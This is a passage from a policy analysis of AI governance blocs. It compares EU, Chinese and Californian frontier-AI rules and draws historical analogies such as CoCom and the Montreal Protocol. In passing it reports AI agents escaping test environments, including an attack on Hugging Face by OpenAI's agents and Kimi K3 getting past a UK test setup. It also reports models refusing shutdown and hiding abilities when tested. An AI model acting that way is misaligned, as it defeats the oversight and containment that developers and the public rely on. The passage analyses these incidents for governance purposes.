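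### Pressure from Washington

The sharpest disputes between the United States and the EU have been over digital laws other than the AI Act. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, who had overseen those laws as a European commissioner, from entering the country. In 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

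A threat like this can protect AI developers too. If Brussels expects a fine to trigger tariffs, it may settle for a promise or delay a decision, even though the Act itself stays the same. The EU is vulnerable to such pressure because it depends on the United States for AI models, chips and defence.

Some European officials expect US pressure to ease. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with the new Congress. But the threat over Google came from the US president, who remains in office until January 2029.

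### An ally that regulates

The EU joined the American coalition Pax Silica while preparing to enforce rules that Washington dislikes. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the State Department on 23 June 2026, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The European Commission presented the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", but Jacob Helberg, speaking for Washington, called it an alternative to projects that stress digital sovereignty, an idea he thinks can lead states to pay for inefficient duplicates.

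France was among the strongest sceptics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article for China's Global Times. The French news site Mediapart described an advanced form of vassalage in an article that infoLibre translated as *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*. However, the Declaration is not binding, and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments together can amend the AI Act.

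It is unclear whether the EU also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories prefer pro-growth policies to strict regulation. The Commission's announcement mentions only the Declaration, and MLex describes the Statement's signatories as countries. Both details suggest that the EU did not sign. Signing would have embarrassed the Commission five weeks before it began to enforce the Act, but it would not have changed the law.

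The record is clearer for the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November. The EU was not among the ten signatories. Member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate only four days earlier, and it did not get a mandate to sign in time, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which relays the Financial Times and Euronews. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week. But on 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine partners. The EU had probably not signed by then, though the article is weak evidence because it may have been describing only the ceremony. No later signature is on record.

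Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists three complaints European governments had about the text: vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to the EU's freedom to regulate. The definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure cover everything from raw materials to ports, so some governments feared Washington could use them to demand new restrictions. The wording mattered because the AI Act attaches legal duties to its own definition of AI. The final text has a footnote explaining that some participants take "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

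Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* argues that Europe could end up sharing the burden of America's rivalry with China without any guarantee of chips, data centres or models in return. One of the five working groups that Tulsa Today lists, on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", may matter more for safety, because it would give American officials a regular meeting at which to press for lighter European rules.

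So far there is little sign that membership has weakened enforcement. The Commission sent its first requests for information two months after it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic at about the time it negotiated over the San Francisco text. Enforcement will face a harder test if the Commission has to choose between fining an American developer and keeping access to that developer's next model.

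### A floor under the race, or a handicap for Europe?

Supporters of a regional law can argue that it makes a race safer even between companies based elsewhere. Suppose two American developers would each like to test a new model for three months, but expect to release it after one because they fear the other will release first. If the law effectively requires three months of testing and neither developer can afford to lose its European customers, both can wait.

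But either company could release the model in the United States after one month and in Europe two months later. The law would then delay access for European users but hardly affect the race. It also doesn't put much pressure on a Chinese developer that earns little in Europe. The Commission could fine such a company but might struggle to collect the money. Europeans could still run any open-weight model they had already downloaded.

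Companies have held products back from Europe, but the best-known cases do not concern the Act's safety duties. In 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation after a dispute over data protection. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. The most serious interruption so far came from a US government order in June 2026, which cut Europeans off from Fable 5 for over two weeks. The Meta and Apple cases show that European rules can delay products, but they do not show that Article 55 has slowed the release of a frontier model in Europe or anywhere else.

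Evidence that AI companies leave Europe to escape regulation is also thin. GIGA reports that places with flexible rules, such as Singapore and the UAE, attract talent and investment, but its clearest example is Chinese start-ups that choose Singapore to get around American trade sanctions, not the AI Act. A company that left Europe would still have to comply with the Act if it sold to Europeans. The Act could still discourage investors from backing European developers, because their home market is the regulated one, and this loss would be hard to see in the data.

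Von der Leyen acknowledged on 30 November that Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models". Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports her warning that a Europe reliant on foreign AI would be "at the mercy of others". The Act is unlikely to be the main cause of the lag. American developers were well ahead before its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and most European start-ups train models far too small to fall under Article 55. Shortages of chips and capital are more plausible causes. The Commission's own plans focus on compute and include seven "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies could train advanced models.

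European leaders now want both common safety rules and a frontier AI industry. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026. On 1 December, several EU ministers backed an international safety agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. A day later, President Macron said Europe could win the race against the United States and China, and wanted to. He was speaking at a summit where eight large companies, including ASML and Mistral, promised joint AI projects, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*.

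If those projects succeed, the EU will add a competitor to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an additional competitor usually makes the race more dangerous. The new developer would at least have binding safety duties from the start, but the Commission would have to enforce them against a company that European governments had helped to build, while its American and Chinese rivals pressed ahead.

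## How do China's AI rules shape a bloc?

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a review, a power that the European Commission lacks. But China's rules mostly apply to services offered inside mainland China, so they put little direct pressure on developers elsewhere. If China's AI bloc adopts shared rules, they will probably spread through technology, money and training rather than Chinese law.

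China has no single AI law. Companies must obey general laws on networks and data, rules issued by government agencies, and mandatory technical standards. Regulators and standards committees also publish non-binding guidelines. For example, the ethics guideline described in SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) gathers existing law and common industry practice without adding new rules.

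### Filing before release

The review system is older than China's chatbots. In 2022 the government began to require some providers of recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video on a phone, to file details with regulators and carry out a security assessment. The requirement applied to algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to a survey of the rules by the law firm Han Kun (2026). In January 2023 the government extended the filing duty to deepfakes and other synthetic media. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services extended it to chatbots and image generators from 15 August 2023.

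A company that wants to launch a chatbot first tests it, or pays someone else to. It sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials there check the documents and may question the chatbot themselves before passing the case to Beijing. The CAC publishes a list of services that have completed the process, and the list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. A company that builds its product on a model already on the list only has to register locally.

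The tests follow a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is officially a recommendation, but a company that ignores it will struggle to get through the filing. A 2024 version by the same committee shows how the testing works. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of legitimate questions, some of them about China's political system and history, so that companies can't pass by making it refuse everything.

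A chatbot can pass this test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive text, but not for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, where one useful answer might be enough. The 2024 version lists 31 risks to test for, and none is a model escaping control. It advises developers to watch for systems that can deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no test for either.

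The government can slow companies down by controlling releases. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The delay concerned public products, and the 2023 measures exempt research and any company that does not offer its model to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything, much as it could under the European AI Act.

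### Political control and public safety

The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or split the country. A provider that finds illegal content must remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. These duties protect the Communist Party's control of public debate. The measures also forbid discrimination and require providers to protect personal data, rules that Western regulators would recognise as ordinary consumer protection.

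Other rules serve both purposes. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people and add hidden information to the file identifying the company that made it. Social media platforms must check for this information and label anything they suspect is synthetic. These rules make fraud harder and help officials trace a satirical video to its source. European law also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, so the two systems share a technical problem even if they treat satire differently.

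Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law added its first article on AI in January 2026. The article, a single sentence, promises state support for research, training data, computing power, ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. It gives developers no specific duty to test their models. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst offences to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Companies can be fined that much for letting critical infrastructure fail or for failing to stop the spread of banned information.

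The newest binding rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Under them, five agencies, including the CAC, regulate services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Zhao, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, links the rules to concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people. Providers must send provincial regulators a safety assessment before launching such a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

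The second assessment would also be useful for frontier models. A developer cannot foresee everything that millions of people will do with a system, and requiring a new test as use grows would catch some of what the first test missed.

Binding Chinese rules deal most thoroughly with forbidden speech, then with fraud, privacy and harm to vulnerable users. They have barely addressed autonomous agents. That began to change in May 2026, when the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final decision. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters the standard would be the first of its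 kind in the world.

### What the AI Safety Governance Framework binds

Chinese officials write most openly about loss of control in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260 has described the danger more concretely each year. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that copied itself and competed with people for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports that models have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities when they noticed a test, and broken out of a test environment to attack real systems. The last of these matches the attack on Hugging Face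 by OpenAI's agents, although the committee names no company. The framework also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

The committee acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which Chinese companies have done most to promote, and that a developer who finds a flaw cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them.

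An appendix to China's AI framework sets out how to manage agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, compares this to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, has a person approve risky actions, and cancels the agent's credentials when it is retired. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but the framework also lists threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", so a government that adopted all of it would also take on Beijing's political concerns.

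The framework is not law, so a Chinese developer can currently ignore its advice on loss of control without breaking any rule. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it "not mandatory" but expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment judged that version 2.0 might preview later standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without passing binding laws. The mandatory agent standard will show whether the advice on loss of control becomes a legal requirement.

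According to ITHome (2025), a Chinese industry alliance expanded its voluntary AI safety commitments in July 2025 to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. A state research academy planned to work with the companies that signed on disclosure and testing.

### Three sets of duties compared

The United States has no general federal law on testing frontier models, so the nearest equivalent is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act will affect AI governance worldwide. The European column below combines the AI Act with the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice.

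| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before release | Assess the service, file it and wait for regulators | Evaluate the model and reduce risks; no permit needed | Publish a summary of the risk assessment; no permit needed |
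| Main subject of the tests | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Reporting of incidents | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within four hours for most companies | Serious incidents, within two days for the most urgent under the Code | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

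China's rules are the strictest about permission, while the other two are stricter about catastrophic risk. A regulator in Brussels would learn little about biological risk from a Chinese filing, and the CAC could not learn from a European safety evaluation whether a chatbot discusses the Tiananmen protests.

The rules on reporting incidents are more alike, but they have gaps. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and break into another company's network, and nobody is hurt. Under the European Code, the developer would probably have to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. China's reporting rule, in force since November 2025, covers network attacks in general and was not written for AI. The victim would have to report the break-in, but might not know that an AI was responsible. In California, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if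 it causes death or injury. The developer might still have to report the escape if the agents had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

An agreement between blocs could start with incidents in which models deceive their developers or escape control, which Chinese officials, European regulators and Californian legislators all identify as a danger. The blocs could agree on a list of such incidents, on what a developer must record, and on how quickly it must tell its own government, without accepting each other's rules on speech. They could also agree on common methods for testing whether an agent can break out of a sealed environment. Neither agreement would require China to admit foreign inspectors or the United States to pass a law on content.

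The overlap between China and California still exists mostly in documents rather than in practice. China's part is largely in a non-binding framework, and California cannot sign a treaty for the United States.

### Do Chinese rules spread as European ones do?

China's market is large enough for a Brussels effect of its own, but foreign companies usually make a separate version for it or stay out. Apple turned to Alibaba's models for AI features on iPhones sold there. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so they don't have to change them to meet its filing rules. The filing system in the 2023 measures also doesn't cover services that Chinese companies offer only abroad, such as a chatbot available only in Kenya. Chinese practices would therefore have to spread in other ways.

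**Technical standards** are the most direct of these. TC260 wants WAICO to help align countries' AI strategies, rules and standards. China already has a standard for giving AI agents identities, which could tie a government to Chinese designs even if it hasn't copied any Chinese law. Carnegie expects China's standards to have effects worldwide because so much AI development happens there. But there is no clear example yet of a WAICO member writing TC260's AI standards into its own law.

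**Open-weight models** keep some of their developers' choices wherever they run. A model trained to avoid criticism of the Chinese government may still avoid it on a server in Nairobi. But retraining can undo these choices. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in the original. Users can remove protections against misuse in the same way. So open weights spread Chinese technology much more reliably than Chinese rules, and the filing system and its officials stay in China.

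Chinese models that can be downloaded also have advantages for safety. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the American models were more restricted and therefore less useful. But researchers reported in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the UK AI Security Institute's test environment. China's agent policy gives Beijing no way to supervise every downloaded copy of such a model.

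**Infrastructure finance** gives Chinese suppliers a foothold before the recipient country has settled its own rules. The Korea Times cites AidData's count of at least 77 low- and middle-income countries with official grants and loans for "projects and activities that use or enable AI technologies", which can include infrastructure as well as AI software. The newspaper gives no period for the count beyond "to date".

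An earlier AidData dataset, *China’s AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (2023), has a clearer scope, covering 155 projects in 65 countries from 2000 to 2017. Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports*, puts their value at nearly $4.5 billion, or about $29 million per project. The figure of 77 countries may come from AidData's newer and much broader *China's Loans and Grants to Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), which records financial commitments up to 2023.

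These figures show that Chinese technology has spread widely, but they provide little evidence about whether Chinese rules have spread with it. The earlier database ends more than four years before China's first regulation of algorithms took effect, so its projects cannot have spread that regulation. To find out whether finance spreads rules, researchers would have to check whether the contracts require Chinese standards, Chinese maintenance or a particular way of storing data.

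**Training programmes** work more slowly. At the Shanghai conference where China offered training places to developing countries, China's economic planning agency published an AI cooperation plan. Its eight actions include affordable computing power, shared open-source tools, joint training and common standards, according to the Chinese industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Officials who learn to assess AI with Chinese materials may later write similar rules, or may choose suppliers whose engineers they know. Others may take the course and still buy American systems, and nobody has yet tracked what trainees do afterwards.

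### An offer to the excluded, or influence over standards?

China's diplomacy addresses a legitimate complaint that many countries are left out of AI governance. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. For the excluded countries, a seat in WAICO and free model weights are worth having even if China benefits too. Beijing also says that the UN should have the main role. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calls for "true multilateralism" and rules based on broad consensus.

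Sceptics see WAICO as a way for China to gather votes and customers. Financial Express describes it as a platform for promoting Beijing's approach, particularly among developing economies. The safety framework gives this view some support, because TC260 uses it to press China's dispute with Washington. The framework lists export controls by "certain countries" as a risk inherent in AI, under supply-chain security. Its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews. If WAICO adopted this list of risks, its members would be endorsing China's case against American chip controls in a document that looked technical.

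Both readings can be true, since a country that offers useful help often expects influence in return. The United States and the EU also promote standards that suit their companies. The smaller members care more about whether they can change what China proposes. The offer is more than a way to sell Chinese products if WAICO's working groups adopt a standard that costs Chinese suppliers business, or let members connect Chinese systems with American and European ones. The sceptics will have been right if the standards follow TC260's drafts and work best with Chinese products.

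## What happened when earlier technologies were governed by blocs?

Pax Silica and WAICO are too new to show whether AI blocs admit more countries or become more closed over time, but earlier blocs have longer records. Western countries kept up an embargo against the Soviet Union for more than 40 years, and during that time several of them founded a group of nuclear exporters with the Soviets. A treaty to protect the ozone layer began with a few dozen members and now includes every country in the United Nations. Regional agreements have shaped world trade for decades.

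### CoCom and the Western embargo

Seven Western countries began coordinating their export controls in January 1950 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. NATO relied on better technology instead of trying to match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and weapons, and CoCom's purpose was to protect that lead in technology.

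CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish members. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubts that the founders ever wrote their agreement down. At first American money held the group together. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in American aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but members still found the committee useful.

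Members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear items, and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. To sell an embargoed item, a company applied to its own government, which took the request to the committee in Paris, where any member could block it. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and turned down 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet American companies had made 419 of the requests, probably because they led the world in computers. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by 1958 as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade.

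The allies resented how Washington used its position. American officials often missed the committee's deadlines, and some foreign companies suspected them of deliberately delaying competitors' sales. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French company won the contract, and the following year Carter reversed his policy.

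The most famous breach of CoCom's export rules took place in the early 1980s. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the controls. The machines cut smoother propellers, which made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. Norwegian police later found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. CoCom relied on exporters to report their own sales, and a declassified CIA assessment called this perhaps CoCom's greatest limitation.

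CoCom could not punish the companies, but the US Congress imposed sanctions on both, and Japan tightened its export law. The Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, but it had an interest in a high figure. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* reports that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked intelligence about the sale to argue for more spending on submarines.

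### Did the embargo hold the Soviet Union back?

In 1987 and 1991, panels of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the intelligence on Soviet technology. Both put the Soviet Union roughly 5 to 10 years behind in most of the important fields, and neither thought it was closing the gap.

Much of the gap probably had nothing to do with CoCom. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) also blames the Soviet system: managers ignored new methods for fear of missing production quotas, and secrecy kept laboratories from learning from one another. Copying Western equipment may have prolonged the lag, because it tied Soviet engineers to outdated designs. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after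 Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. But Moscow lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests they did some harm.

Soviet agents also obtained much of what the embargo withheld. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave Western intelligence details of the Soviet program to collect technology, which employed tens of thousands of people. Between 1976 and 1980 the program fully met more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents, about half of all requests. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they obtained were under export controls. The National Academies caution that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their success, but the Academies' panel still judged that espionage, which export controls cannot stop, was the Soviet military's most valuable source of technology.

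The panel estimated that American controls also led to the loss of $9.3 billion in sales and 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987) reports that Stephen Bryen, a senior Pentagon official, rejected that conclusion and defended the programme as very effective. Nobody can tell whether CoCom made the arms race more dangerous, because the race began before the embargo and had many other causes.

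CoCom's treatment of China changed with American fears. During the Korean War, members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a difference they ended in 1957. In 1985, when the United States and China both saw the Soviet Union as a threat, the United States persuaded the other members to give China easier terms than the Soviets, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). A bloc can therefore loosen its restrictions on one rival when both fear another.

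The Soviet Union never joined CoCom. Members dissolved it in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet collapse, and in 1996 replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia. Amodei's entente would also have admitted its rival only after the rival had given up competing.

China today is much harder to exclude than the Soviet Union was. It trades with almost every country, and its developers release models within months of the American frontier. Theft would also bring it faster results, because someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough compute to run them, whereas a Soviet engineer with a stolen chip still needed a factory that could copy it.

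### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, responded by arranging secret talks among the main nuclear exporters (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014). The Soviet Union was one of the seven founding members of the resulting group, along with the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Japan and West Germany.

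In 1975 the nuclear exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would sell only to countries that accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also promised restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, since both can make material for bombs.

France was the most reluctant member. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons, and it feared that poorer countries would see the exporters as a cartel. Kissinger persuaded it to join by promising that the group would decide by consensus. This weakened the rules, because France opposed requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. Disagreement over this and other next steps stopped the meetings in 1978. They resumed only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme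 had advanced, and members then adopted the stricter inspections. They later made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

The superpowers kept racing each other, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly doubled in the decade after the group first met. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many experts once expected.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) credit much of the nuclear nonproliferation regime's success to collusion between Washington and Moscow, which together forced some states to comply. They argue that the superpowers could do this only because most other states complied willingly as part of a wider bargain. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review for the scholarly forum ISSF, puts more weight on the fact that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear strength, which left each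 vulnerable to the other. If Nuti is right, an AI bloc that tries to get far ahead before it negotiates may be giving up one of the conditions that made the superpowers' cooperation possible.

Cooperation among exporters is also fragile. The group now has 48 members, including China, and its guidelines are still voluntary. Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that exporters find it harder to cooperate when several great powers compete. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is already weakening the system.

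The United States and China could try something similar with AI, agreeing to keep models that can help design pathogens out of the hands of terrorists and other states while they continue to compete. However, a company can sell a nuclear reactor without giving away the ability to build more, while a developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the whole product, so China would have to stop its companies from publishing such models. A suppliers' group also would not prevent its own members' laboratories from losing control of their AI, because it restricts only what members pass to others.

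### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They do the same damage wherever they are released, so each country could leave the cuts to others. Countries nevertheless joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol quickly. It had 163 ratifications by 1997, according to the OECD, and every UN member had joined by 2009.

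Part of the reason was that the treaty penalized countries for staying out. Article 4, in the text published by UNEP, required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990. Brack explains that a non-member could escape the trade restrictions by submitting data showing that it followed the same limits. The restrictions therefore depended on a country's conduct rather than its alliances. Brack also reports that negotiators later disagreed about what the restrictions had been for. Some had wanted above all to get more countries to join, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving abroad to escape the rules.

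Countries had other incentives to join besides avoiding trade penalties. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs, and both joined within two years. Developing countries also got more time. For example, they had until 2010 to stop producing halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while rich countries had to stop by 1994. It is hard to say how much each incentive contributed, because all of them were in place when most countries joined.

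Substitutes for CFCs made the treaty affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it could profit from selling the replacements. The treaty allowed exceptions where no good substitute existed, as for some asthma inhalers. Without substitutes, countries would have had to give up refrigeration, and few would probably have joined.

Members could also measure whether a country complied. The treaty defines a country's consumption by a simple sum:

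consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that makes 100 tonnes of an ozone-depleting chemical, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Officials then weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of the most harmful halon counts as ten tonnes of a common CFC. From 1993, under the original text, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those exports counted against a country's own allowance.

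Scientists can check these reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Unlike CFCs, AI has no agreed substitute and no simple measure. Tegmark's "tool AI" comes closest to a substitute, but a government that hopes to gain military superiority from more powerful systems would not accept it. No country expected CFCs to give it power over its rivals. Compute is the closest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs, but measuring it misses dangerous models that need little of it.

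### Building blocks or stumbling blocks?

The question of whether blocs widen to include more countries comes up most directly with regional trade agreements. In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade blocs are building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to free trade for all. Members of a bloc such as the EU or South America's Mercosur charge each other low tariffs or none. They charge most outsiders the "most-favoured-nation" tariff, the standard rate for trading partners without a special deal. If blocs are stumbling blocks, we would expect countries that favour their partners to keep this standard tariff high.

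A bloc can also give its members a reason to lower their tariffs on outsiders. Suppose a country charges a 20 percent tariff on machines, which an outsider sells for $100 and a partner sells for $110. The country buys from the outsider, and its government collects $20 on each machine. It then signs a deal that removes the tariff for the partner. The partner's machine now costs buyers $110 and the outsider's still costs $120, so they switch to the partner. The country pays $10 more to foreign sellers for each machine and collects no tariff. If it cuts its standard tariff to 5 percent, the outsider's machine costs $105 and buyers return to it.

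Tariff data mostly support the hopeful view. In *Are Trade Blocs Building or Stumbling Blocks?*, Baldwin and Seghezza compared more than a million tariffs in 23 large trading nations. Where a country's standard tariffs were high, its tariffs for partners tended to be high too, which is the opposite of what we would expect if blocs were stumbling blocks. This may only mean that the same industries win protection against partners and non-partners alike, in which case blocs are neither building blocks nor stumbling blocks.

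In *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, Kuenzel and Sharma (2020) used global data from 2001 to 2010 to try to isolate the effect of trade deals on standard tariffs. They estimate that when trade deals lower a country's average tariff by one percentage point, the country cuts its standard tariff by 0.42 points. The effect came mainly from agreements that covered many policies besides tariffs. But in 2006 the economist Nuno Limão found that the United States had cut its standard tariffs less on goods it imported under special deals. The effect may depend on the country and the kind of agreement.

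The trade evidence is only partly encouraging for AI. It shows that bloc members can have selfish reasons to treat outsiders better, as chipmakers who want to sell to China do. But lowering tariffs is itself a step towards free trade, whereas selling more chips to outsiders does not in itself persuade them to test their models.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

The blocs that widened or worked with a rival had several features in common, though none had all of them to the same degree.

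| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Montreal Protocol | Trade agreements | AI blocs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included rivals? | Only in its successor | From the start | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Can outsiders join by meeting a known standard? | No | Members must also agree | Yes | Rarely | WAICO is open but has no safety standard; Washington chooses its partners |
| Do rivals share a danger? | China and the West both feared the Soviet Union | The spread of nuclear weapons | Ozone loss | Usually not | Yes, if they take misuse and loss of control seriously |
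| Can members verify the limits? | Poorly | Partly, through inspections | Yes | Yes, tariffs are public | Partly for chips and large data centres, poorly for models |
| Can members afford the limits? | At a cost in sales | Yes, the superpowers kept their own weapons | Yes, with substitutes and funding | Usually | Probably for limits on sharing; less so for limits on their own models |

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of a shared danger. The nuclear exporters acted after India's test and toughened their rules after the discoveries in Iraq. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have a similar effect, since it alarmed both Amodei and the committee that wrote China's safety framework. The talks between Washington and Beijing will show whether it alarmed their governments enough to act.

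Open accession is the easiest condition to create. An AI bloc could copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption by giving outsiders better access to chips if they test frontier models to a published standard, even if they never join. Verification will take longer, because inspectors would need ways to check how developers use their chips.

The nuclear case therefore looks like a more realistic model for the next few years than the ozone treaty. A deal to keep dangerous abilities from third parties would require less of each side than a limit on its own frontier models, but it would also do less to slow the race.

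### The trouble with arguing from four cases

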